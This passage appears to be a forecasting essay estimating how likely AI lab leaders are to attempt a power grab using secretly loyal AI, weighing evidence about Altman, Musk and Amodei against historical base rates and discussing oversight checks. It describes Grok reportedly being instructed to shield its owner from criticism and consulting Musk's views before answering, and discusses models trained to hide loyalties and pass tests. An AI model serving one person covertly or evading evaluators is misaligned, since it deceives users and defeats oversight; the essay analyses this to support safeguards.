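In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a 16,000-word profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which they discuss on *Lawfare Daily* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that they drew on more than 100 interviews and on seventy pages of messages and personnel documents that Ilya Sutskever had compiled for the board. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that they described memos by Sutskever, Amodei and others as an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations. Altman called the profile "incendiary" in a statement he posted after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article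 and Molotov Cocktail Attack*).

Some of these colleagues repeated their complaints under oath that spring, in a lawsuit Musk had filed in 2024. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman broke a promise to keep it a nonprofit. The Standard reports that his lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to people. When the lawyers asked Murati whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." Sutskever testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year. Documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI.

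Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that he generally recused himself when his investments might conflict with his job. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said Altman had been forthright about those conflicts. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. The company's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of "character assassination".

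On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). They did not decide whether his claims were true because, under the verdict form, they were to skip the questions about OpenAI's conduct once they had reached that finding (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its conclusion. She has since moved on to competition claims by Musk and xAI and to OpenAI's counterclaims, and has appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case.

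A would-be usurper is probably somewhat more likely than an ordinary executive to have a record like Altman's, because he would have to deceive his directors. But ambitious founders often make colleagues resentful, and a manager who hid things just to avoid arguments would draw the same complaints. The likelihood ratio is probably above 1 but below 2, the value that seemed reasonable for commercial fraud.

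The number of accusers also adds less evidence than it would if their accusations were independent. Five independent accusations, each with a ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of about 7.6 and raise a 2% prior to 13%. But these accusers worked together, described many of the same events and shared their complaints with one another, and the directors relied partly on what Sutskever gave them. A forecaster should treat their accusations as one well-documented accusation, or perhaps two.

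Altman's quick return has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since any chief executive whose staff wanted him back would probably have accepted. It is much better evidence about his ability to seize power than about his willingness, because OpenAI's board had the legal right to remove him but could not keep him out.

### Musk's candour

A San Francisco jury found in March 2026 that two of Musk's posts had misled investors, though it rejected the claim that he had run a wider scheme to defraud them. In one of the posts, in May 2022, he wrote that his purchase of Twitter was "temporarily on hold" because he wanted information about fake accounts. Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026) reports that in July the judge upheld the finding on this post and set aside the finding on the other.

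Musk appealed, and in a November brief his lawyers argued that the shareholders had not shown that his statements caused their losses. In a separate case, he agreed in May to pay $1.5 million to settle the SEC's accusation that he disclosed his first Twitter stake too late.

The post is better established than most of the allegations against Altman, but it is weak evidence about whether Musk would seize a state. The shareholders alleged that he was trying to get out of a deal he regretted or to lower the price, and many buyers with no interest in political power have done the same. Someone who would seize a state might be a little more willing to ignore the rules, so the ratio is slightly above 1.

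### The 2017 struggle over OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars and would have to set up a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the role of chief executive, and that the others refused. That is one party's account of a dispute that later went to court, but emails from the time support part of it.

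On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". The text in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* also shows why they doubted his assurances. He had said he hated being a chief executive, yet insisted on the job so that everyone would know who was in charge. They feared he would keep absolute control once the company made real progress, even if he did not intend to at the time. Musk had told them they could always leave, and they answered that by then the company would matter far more than any individual.

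By Musk's account, he did not want to control the final AGI. In an email earlier that month, he had written that he would control the company at first but that this would change quickly. After receiving the objections, he told the others either to leave and start something themselves or to continue as a nonprofit.

Musk's demands for control would look unremarkable in most start-ups. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled most of the votes at Facebook, now Meta, since it went public, and investors see that as a founder protecting his position. If 90% of would-be usurpers and 60% of other founders in Musk's place would have insisted on control, the ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 2% prior to about 3%. The episode is stronger evidence than an ordinary fight over shares because Musk's colleagues had told him they were worried about a dictatorship. But he also thought that Hassabis might create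 one, and a frightened but well-meaning founder could have wanted control for that reason.

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement during the negotiations, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the exchange. Altman was openly interested in politics that year. He published a platform and offered to support candidates for office in California, as many rich people lawfully do. The question expresses a suspicion rather than describing something Altman did, so it should hardly change the estimate for him.

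Brockman has since worked with Altman for nine years, which suggests that he overcame his doubts. But he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, so he has reasons to stay even if he doesn't trust Altman. Sutskever later supported Altman's dismissal and then left the company.

### Musk in government

Musk is the only lab leader who has recently held a post in a national government. He spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. In January 2025 Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Musk led in practice. Its staff gained access to agencies' payment and personnel systems, pushed through large job cuts and helped dismantle the US Agency for International Development.

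Opponents sued, arguing that Musk was using powers the Constitution reserves for Senate-confirmed officials. A White House official told a court that Musk was an adviser with no formal authority to make decisions. In March a federal judge found that Musk had probably acted unconstitutionally in shutting down the aid agency, but an appeals court soon suspended the order. Musk left at the end of May, around the time his temporary appointment was due to run out, and within days he was quarrelling publicly with Trump.

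His donations belong on rung four (buying political influence) and are lawful in the United States. His government work is harder to place because courts have not finally decided whether he exceeded his authority. An elected president invited him in and could dismiss him, so this was not an attempt to take over the state. A person who wanted to seize power would value that access, but so would a businessman who thought the government wasted money.

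Very few executives have done anything similar, so the likelihood ratio could be high, but nobody knows whether would-be usurpers seek such posts much more often than other executives do. A ratio moderately above 1 seems fair. His departure on schedule is only slightly reassuring, because he had no real chance of staying against Trump's wishes.

### Grok's political answers

Rung five is building AI that secretly serves one person, and the nearest public evidence concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok had standing instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May Grok began responding to unrelated questions by bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had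 often posted about. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions.

Two months later users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had inferred that it should find out what the company or Musk thought, and xAI rewrote the instructions to stop this. Musk has also said openly that he wanted to change Grok's answers because he thought the model repeated the views of established media. He says his aim is an AI that seeks the truth.

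Musk's open efforts to change Grok's politics have a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, because newspaper owners have pushed their own politics for centuries without wanting to overthrow a government. An instruction to Grok to protect him from criticism would be more worrying if he had ordered it, but there is no public evidence that he did. If xAI's explanation is right, an employee protected Musk's reputation without being asked. That would not be evidence about Musk's intentions, but it would show how a system could become biased towards its owner without his planning it.

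A would-be usurper would also try to avoid behaviour as easy to detect as Grok's. Users noticed it within days because it appeared in the answers or in instructions they could extract. The secret loyalties that Forethought describes would not change ordinary answers.

### What the leaders say about power

Amodei and Altman have both warned about people in their own position. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei listed AI companies as a danger, directly after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his reasons, which include the companies' control of large data centres and their daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. He said the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny". Fortune (2026) reports that he later told a podcast he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power had become concentrated, "almost overnight,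 almost by accident".

Altman wrote in April 2026 that the best answer he could find was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring", according to The Decoder. He testified in May that he and the other founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he repeated the warning in August. OpenAI likewise says in *Our principles* that it prefers a future in which power is widely held to one in which a few companies control superintelligence.

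These statements are weak evidence because a would-be usurper has nearly as much reason to make them as an honest leader. They reassure employees, customers and officials, and take almost no effort to make. If 90% of ordinary lab leaders and 80% of would-be usurpers would make them, the likelihood ratio is about 0.89, which lowers a 2% prior only to 1.8%. The 2017 emails illustrate the problem, since Brockman and Sutskever thought that Musk's conduct in the negotiations contradicted his assurance that he did not want to control AGI.

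Amodei's warning is slightly more informative than a general call for fairness because it invites regulators to look at his own company. But Anthropic gains customers and recruits from its reputation for taking risks seriously, so the warning may have helped the company at least as much as it hurt it.

Specific proposals should count for more than warnings if they would bind the person who makes them. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and a requirement that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. It also committed to never building superintelligence if that would mean giving up human control, according to The Free Press Journal. These rules mainly address the risk of AI escaping human control. A leader whose systems obeyed only him could comply with them fully, because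 a human would still be in control.

### Commitments that would cost a usurper more

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act can reveal something that words cannot. Employers can't easily see which applicants are able. If less able people find a degree much harder to earn, fewer of them will get one, so employers can learn something about applicants from their degrees even if the course taught nothing useful. But an act that is equally hard for everyone reveals little, however hard it is.

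Altman's decision to take no shares in OpenAI may have cost him tens of billions of dollars, judging by Brockman's stake. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he now says he should have followed Brockman's advice to take equity. The decision is evidence against greed, but not against a desire for power. A leader who wanted to seize power would lose no more money by refusing shares than an honest leader would, and might care less about losing it, so the likelihood ratio for a power grab is about 1.

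OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models in September 2026 has the same weakness. The company says it lost real ground to competitors by pausing to work on safety and security. A would-be usurper would also want to fix systems that escaped their operators, since he would need them to obey him.

Letting outsiders inspect the company is different, because someone with a secret loyalty would have far more to lose from it. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. How much those promises reveal depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

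Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* reports. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Any company with valuable trade secrets would bargain this way, so the episode is only weak evidence of whether a leader is a would-be usurper or an ordinary executive.

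Anthropic announced its first detailed terms for independent evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

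Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and Anthropic pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, although evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

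OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks that may be true, but notes that Altman's pledge went further than the accord.

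OpenAI's position is harder to judge because of a dispute over three employees it dismissed in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If the two men are right, a would-be usurper would be more likely than an ordinary executive to dismiss them, since insiders who talk to evaluators are the most likely to expose him. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals are almost no evidence of Altman's intentions.

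METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest evidence of restraint in any leader's record so far. If 60% of ordinary lab leaders but only 30% of would-be usurpers would accept such terms, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and a 2% prior that a leader is a would-be usurper falls to 1%. The true effect is probably smaller, because METR studies many risks and the published terms don't show that its six staff could find a well-hidden loyalty in a model. Evaluators can also make a power grab harder, regardless of what they reveal about the leader's character.

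A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. An executive who feared losing to competitors would want that change as much as one who hoped to seize power, so the removal is little evidence about Amodei's ambitions. But it is a good reason to give less weight to any promise that a company can withdraw by itself.

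A leader who planned to install a secret loyalty could admit evaluators now and send them away before he began. METR would at least know it had lost access and could tell the public. If METR lost access just as Anthropic's models became able to replace its engineers, and the company gave no convincing ordinary reason, that would be much stronger evidence than anything Amodei has said about power.

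## Turning the classes into a range

The range should estimate the probability that a lab leader with a real opportunity to seize power tries to do so at any point while the opportunity lasts. An opportunity is real if the leader controls AI that gives him at least an even chance of taking over a state, and he knows it. Davidson told Filan that secretly loyal systems making up a tenth of the total could be enough, provided the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The attempt begins when the leader turns his systems against the government, so installing a secret loyalty does not count by itself.

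### Which classes measure the right act

| Class | Rate | Rung measured | Same act | Opportunity | Incentives and restraints | Selection | Countable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of large firms | 10% a year (securities fraud) | About 1 (misleading investors) | No | Almost none | Partly alike | Weak match | Yes |
| Venture-backed founders | No reliable rate | 1 to 3 | No | Almost none | Partly alike | Good match | No |
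| Heads of nonprofits | 0.1% a year (reported theft or misuse of assets) | None | No | Almost none | Poor match | Poor match | Yes |
| Military officers | 0.4% to 4% over ten years | 6 | Yes | Some | Poor match | Poor match | Partly |
| Presidents at a term limit | 23% per final term | 6, though some cases fall short | Partly | Yes | Partly alike | Poor match | Yes |
| Heads of democratic governments | About 5% over five years | 6 | Yes | Some | Partly alike | Poor match | Mostly |

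The range excludes executives, founders and heads of nonprofits because their rates are for fraud or theft, or because they have no rate at all. Founders are excluded even though they are the best match on selection, because they have no record of the act. The range also excludes the custodians of the first atomic bombs, because they represent a single episode and had little chance to take over their own country.

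The other three classes still need some judgement before they yield a rate per opportunity.

| Class | Sourced | Illustrative judgement | Rate used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents at a term limit | 54 of 234 tried to stay | A third of those attempts were legitimate | 15% |
| Heads of democratic governments | 38 self-coup attempts from 1946 to the start of 2021 | An average of 50 democracies; five years in office | 5% |
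| Military officers | Coups in 2.2% of country-years | 16 officers per country able to lead one; ten years in post | 1.4% |

Counting a final term, five years in office and ten years in post as one opportunity each is another judgement call. It probably makes the two lower rates too low, because many heads of government and officers never had close to an even chance of success.

### When nobody in a class has tried

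A historian could bring business leaders back into the estimate by listing those who really could have taken over their own country. Nobody has compiled such a list. If it had 20 people on it and none had tried, the observed rate would be zero, but 20 people are far too few to show that no such leader ever would try.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If s people out of n did something, the estimated chance that the next person will do it is

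(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession amounts to adding two imaginary people to the list, one who tried and one who didn't. If none of the 20 people on the list tried, the estimated probability is 1/22, or 4.5%.

The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the true rate instead of an estimate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no attempts among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so the rule uses 3/n as the limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new operation. For 20 people, the rule gives a limit of 15%, compared with an exact limit of 13.9%, but they state the rule for groups of more than 30.

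Other reasonable formulas give different answers. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction. One class was past inventions that people might have feared would cause extinction, none of which did. His formula for that class, 1/(2n + 2), gives 2.4% for 20 people, about half of Laplace's figure.

The formulas give different results because they start from different assumptions about the rate. Laplace's rule treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so a forecaster who uses it starts out thinking it quite possible that more than half of such business leaders would try to seize power. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that such assumptions are unrealistic for rare events and that forecasters should use what they already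 know. In their example, a new dye for medical scans caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of serious reactions at 1.8%. Allowing for the known risk of the old dye, 15 in 10,000, lowers that limit to about 0.11%.

A forecaster could treat the 20 business leaders the same way. If he expected them to behave like presidents at a term limit, but gave that comparison only as much weight as 10 observed cases, he would start with 1.5 attempts in 10. None of the 20 leaders tried, so adding them makes 1.5 in 30, or 5%.

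A high estimate, such as the 15% limit, isn't always the cautious one. Winkler and his co-authors describe a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule of three to get a high estimate of the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8%. With their best estimate of the rate, it was 5.3%, so the high estimate had made the danger look smaller.

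The same thing could happen with a lab leader who sends away his outside evaluators. Suppose 60% of would-be usurpers would do this without a good reason, and none of 20 ordinary leaders did. The likelihood ratio is 4 if we take 15% as the rate for ordinary leaders, and about 13 if we use Laplace's 4.5%.

### Why only people who had the chance count

The historian's list must include only people who could have acted. If 18 of the 20 never had a real chance, only two count, and Laplace's rule gives 1/4, or 25%, instead of 4.5%. The exact upper limit rises from 13.9% to 78%.

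Adding people who had no opportunity can make almost any group look safe. None of the chief executives of Dyck and colleagues' 2,757 companies is known to have tried, so Laplace's rule gives 0.04% for that group.

Freitas-Groff gives an example of how much the rate depends on the number of members in the class, even when the extinctions are the same. Half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon after humans arrived. The rate is 50% if humans are the only species in the class. It falls to 6.25% when averaged over the eight species of great ape, seven of which caused no known extinctions, and to 0.11% when averaged over about 450 species of primate.

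In many historical cases, it will be unclear whether the leader was in a position to act. A historian who gives each of the 20 leaders a 50% chance of having been in that position can count them as about 10 people. Laplace's rule then gives 1/12, or about 8%.

### Pooling the three remaining classes

The three usable rates are 15%, 5% and 1.4%. One way to combine them is to convert each into log-odds, take a weighted average, and convert the result back:

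log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A log-odds average reflects proportional differences between small probabilities. Changing one class from 1.4% to 0.14% would barely affect an ordinary average, but it would lower a log-odds average a good deal. A rate of exactly zero would make the whole pooled estimate zero, which is another reason not to assign zero to a class with no recorded events.

The weights are judgements, and Freitas-Groff shows one way of making them openly. He started with equal weights, reduced those of classes that largely duplicated one another, and gave a class more weight when he thought it had a much stronger case. He gave the most weight to the effect of intelligent species on other animals, followed by other threats of human extinction. He invited readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet. His study concerns AI escaping human control and is several years old, so only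 its method is useful here.

The weights should be 50% for presidents at a term limit, 25% for heads of democratic governments and 25% for officers. The first two classes include some of the same people, so they should start with 25% each rather than a third each, which leaves 50% for officers. Presidents at a term limit should then get 25 percentage points from the officers' share, because each of these presidents had to choose by a set date whether to leave or try to stay.

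The log-odds of the three rates are −1.73, −2.94 and −4.25. Their weighted average is −2.67, which converts to 6.5%. The table shows how other weights change the result.

| Weights (term-limited presidents / heads of democratic governments / officers) | Log-odds average | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| Equal thirds | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 10.8% | 12.6% |
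| 10 / 10 / 80 | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The weights matter more than the uncertainty in any one rate. With the original weights, raising the officers' rate from 0.4% to 4% raises the log-odds result only from 4.8% to 8.3%. Counting every attempt to evade a term limit as a power grab raises the presidents' rate to 23% and also gives a result of 8.3%.

People disagree about which average to use. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary one. In its example, two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%, which have a log-odds average of 3.2% and an ordinary average of 5.5%. Log-odds averaging makes sense if each class is an imperfect measurement of the same willingness. If a forecaster thinks lab leaders behave exactly like one of the classes but doesn't know which, the ordinary average is correct, because it weights each possible rate by the chance that it is the true one.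 Both descriptions fit lab leaders to some extent, so a forecaster should treat the gap between 6.5% and 9.1% as part of the uncertainty.

The gap is modest because the three rates are fairly close together. Some of Freitas-Groff's classes had rates near zero, and his two averages for extinction risk over fifty years were 3.75% and 0.03%.

### From the pool to a lab leader

The 6.5% figure is for politicians and officers, so a forecaster still has to adjust it for lab leaders. Lab leaders probably have less incentive to seize power than presidents do, which should lower the figure, but with loyal AI they wouldn't need followers, which should raise it.

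Nobody has measured either effect. Suppose, for illustration, that together they could divide or multiply the odds by three. The 6.5% then becomes a range of about 2% to 17%. This isn't a confidence interval, because the factor of three is a guess.

A range of 2% to 17% is a more sensible summary than the 0.7% to 27% a forecaster would get by combining the extreme weights with the extreme adjustments. Each extreme is unlikely, and all of them occurring together is much less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar point about the rule of three, that multiplying several upper limits gives a result far more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. The extremes are still worth keeping as a warning.

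Evidence about a particular leader changes the estimate less than the choice of weights does. If his whole record has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the estimate rises from 6.5% to 9.4%. If the ratio is 0.7, for example because he has accepted serious outside inspection, the estimate falls to 4.6%.

### The chance that any leader tries

If n leaders have a real opportunity and decide independently, each with probability p of taking it, the chance that at least one tries is

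1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance is 3% for each of six leaders, the chance for at least one of them is about 17%. At 6.5% each, it is 33%, and the range of 2% to 17% for each leader becomes roughly 13% to 67% for the group. Freitas-Groff made a similar calculation for critical AI incidents, defined as those that kill or nearly kill many people or seriously disrupt a country. An 11% chance for each major AI company became a 65% chance that at least one of them would have such an incident.

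Lab leaders' decisions are probably not independent, because the leaders watch one another and would face the same crisis. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, either all six would try or none would, and the chance of any attempt would be 3%. In a more realistic example, there is a 10% chance of a frightening race, in which each leader has a 25% chance of trying. Without such a race, each has a chance of about 0.6%. The average for each leader is still 3%, but the chance that at least one tries is about 11%, compared with 17% if their decisions were independent.

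Correlation lowers the chance of at least one attempt only if each leader's average chance of making one stays the same. A race that made every leader afraid of the others would probably raise that average. It would also make simultaneous attempts more likely, and a government might find two at once much harder to stop than one.

The leaders' chances of making an attempt are also linked because the rate is uncertain. If one leader turns out to be more willing than expected, the others probably are too. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the full range of possible rates in the calculation. With no attempts in 20 cases and Laplace's assumptions, this gives a 22% chance that at least one of the next six people will try. Treating the rate as exactly 4.5% gives 24%. The difference is small here but would grow with a larger group.

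### Multiplying by the chance of an opportunity

All these figures assume that a leader gets an opportunity to grab power. If a given leader has a 20% chance of ever getting one (also an illustrative figure), a 6.5% chance of taking it becomes a 1.3% chance that he will ever attempt a power grab. The range of 2% to 17% becomes about 0.5% to 3.4%. If all six leaders get their opportunity in the same 20% of futures, the 17% chance that at least one tries becomes 3.3%.

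So one person can say "17%" and another "3%" without disagreeing, as long as they mean the same thing by an opportunity, think it equally likely, and rate the leaders' willingness the same.

The chance of an opportunity depends mostly on technology and oversight. The AI Futures Project thinks a takeover by a chief executive is less likely if developers can solve alignment only during a government-coordinated slowdown, because officials would then be watching inside the companies. Davidson told Filan that a plotter would also face a hard, perhaps impossible, engineering problem. An automated military might run on hundreds of specialised AI systems, and the company's AI would have to keep all of them under the plotter's control while human contractors checked the designs. A reader who agrees with him has reason to use a figure well below 20%.

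### Common errors

A forecaster who chooses a class after seeing its rate will usually apply standards unevenly. He might exclude officers because they need followers but keep presidents, who need them too. Fixing the tests and weights in advance makes this harder.

Counting the same evidence twice is harder to notice. A forecaster might give extra weight to presidents because lab leaders, like them, are used to being in charge. If he then applies a likelihood ratio of 1.5 because a particular leader likes being in charge, the prior already includes part of that evidence. Counting it twice in full would raise 6.5% to 13.5% instead of 9.4%. He can catch the error by listing the reasons for the starting figure beside the reasons for changing it and checking whether any fact appears in both lists.

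Averaging rates for different acts produces a meaningless number. If the 41% rate at which companies misreport their accounts got a quarter of the weight, the pool would rise from 6.5% to 11%. That figure wouldn't be the rate of any one act, because some of the people behind it misstated earnings and others sent in troops. The mistake is easy to miss because 11% looks plausible. Giving a quarter of the weight to the 0.04% rate for chief executives who never had an opportunity would instead lower the pool to 1.8%.

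A single figure without a range suggests knowledge that nobody has. The 6.5% comes from three sourced counts and about a dozen judgements, and the decimal place is only there so readers can check the arithmetic. A forecaster who reports only that number should at least be able to say which judgement would double it. Changing the adjustment for a leader who needs no followers could easily double the figure.

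### Which decisions depend on the figure

A check on lab leaders is worth adopting if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that a leader has a 20% chance of getting an opportunity to seize power, that half of attempts succeed, and that a check would stop half of those successes. The check then has about a 0.1% chance of preventing a successful power grab by that leader at the bottom of the 2% to 17% range, and about a 0.9% chance at the top. A check that does less than 0.1% as much harm as a power grab is worth adopting anywhere in the range, and one that does more than 0.9% as much is not worth adopting on these grounds alone. Where the estimate falls in the range matters only for checks between those two thresholds.

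Several checks are probably easy enough to be worth adopting at an estimate of 2%. The AI Futures Project recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies. In its story, the chief executive gets the access he needs by asking a few submissive employees. A company could guard against this by requiring several people to approve any change to training or monitoring. Davidson suggested separating the team that shapes a model's goals from the team that tests it, because people who can see the tests could train a disloyal model to pass them. These measures also help against spies and AI with hidden goals, so the risk of a power grab doesn't have to justify them on its own.

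The checks should also cover every leader. Suppose one of six leaders has a worrying record and a 9.4% chance of taking an opportunity, while each of the other five has a 6.5% chance. Checking only the leader with the worrying record would cover less than a quarter of the expected attempts.

The case for more burdensome measures does depend on the estimate. The AI Futures Project also wants tamper-proof oversight of everyone who works at a leading AI company by the time AI can hide its goals, and a rule that powerful models used inside the company must follow the company's published standards. Both could slow research. Limiting how far one company may pull ahead of its rivals would have even greater drawbacks, since it could delay useful products and might help a foreign competitor. A government whose estimate was 17% could reasonably accept drawbacks that it would reject at 2%.

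Merging the leading companies into one government project would take the opportunity to seize power away from lab leaders and could hand it to a head of state. Presidents at a term limit have the highest rate in the pool, so even if the rate for lab leaders were 17%, it would not follow that the merger made a power grab less likely. Whether it did would depend on the limits placed on whoever ran the project. Davidson told Filan that a carefully designed single project could be safer than the present arrangement, but that several companies under strict regulation would probably be safer still.
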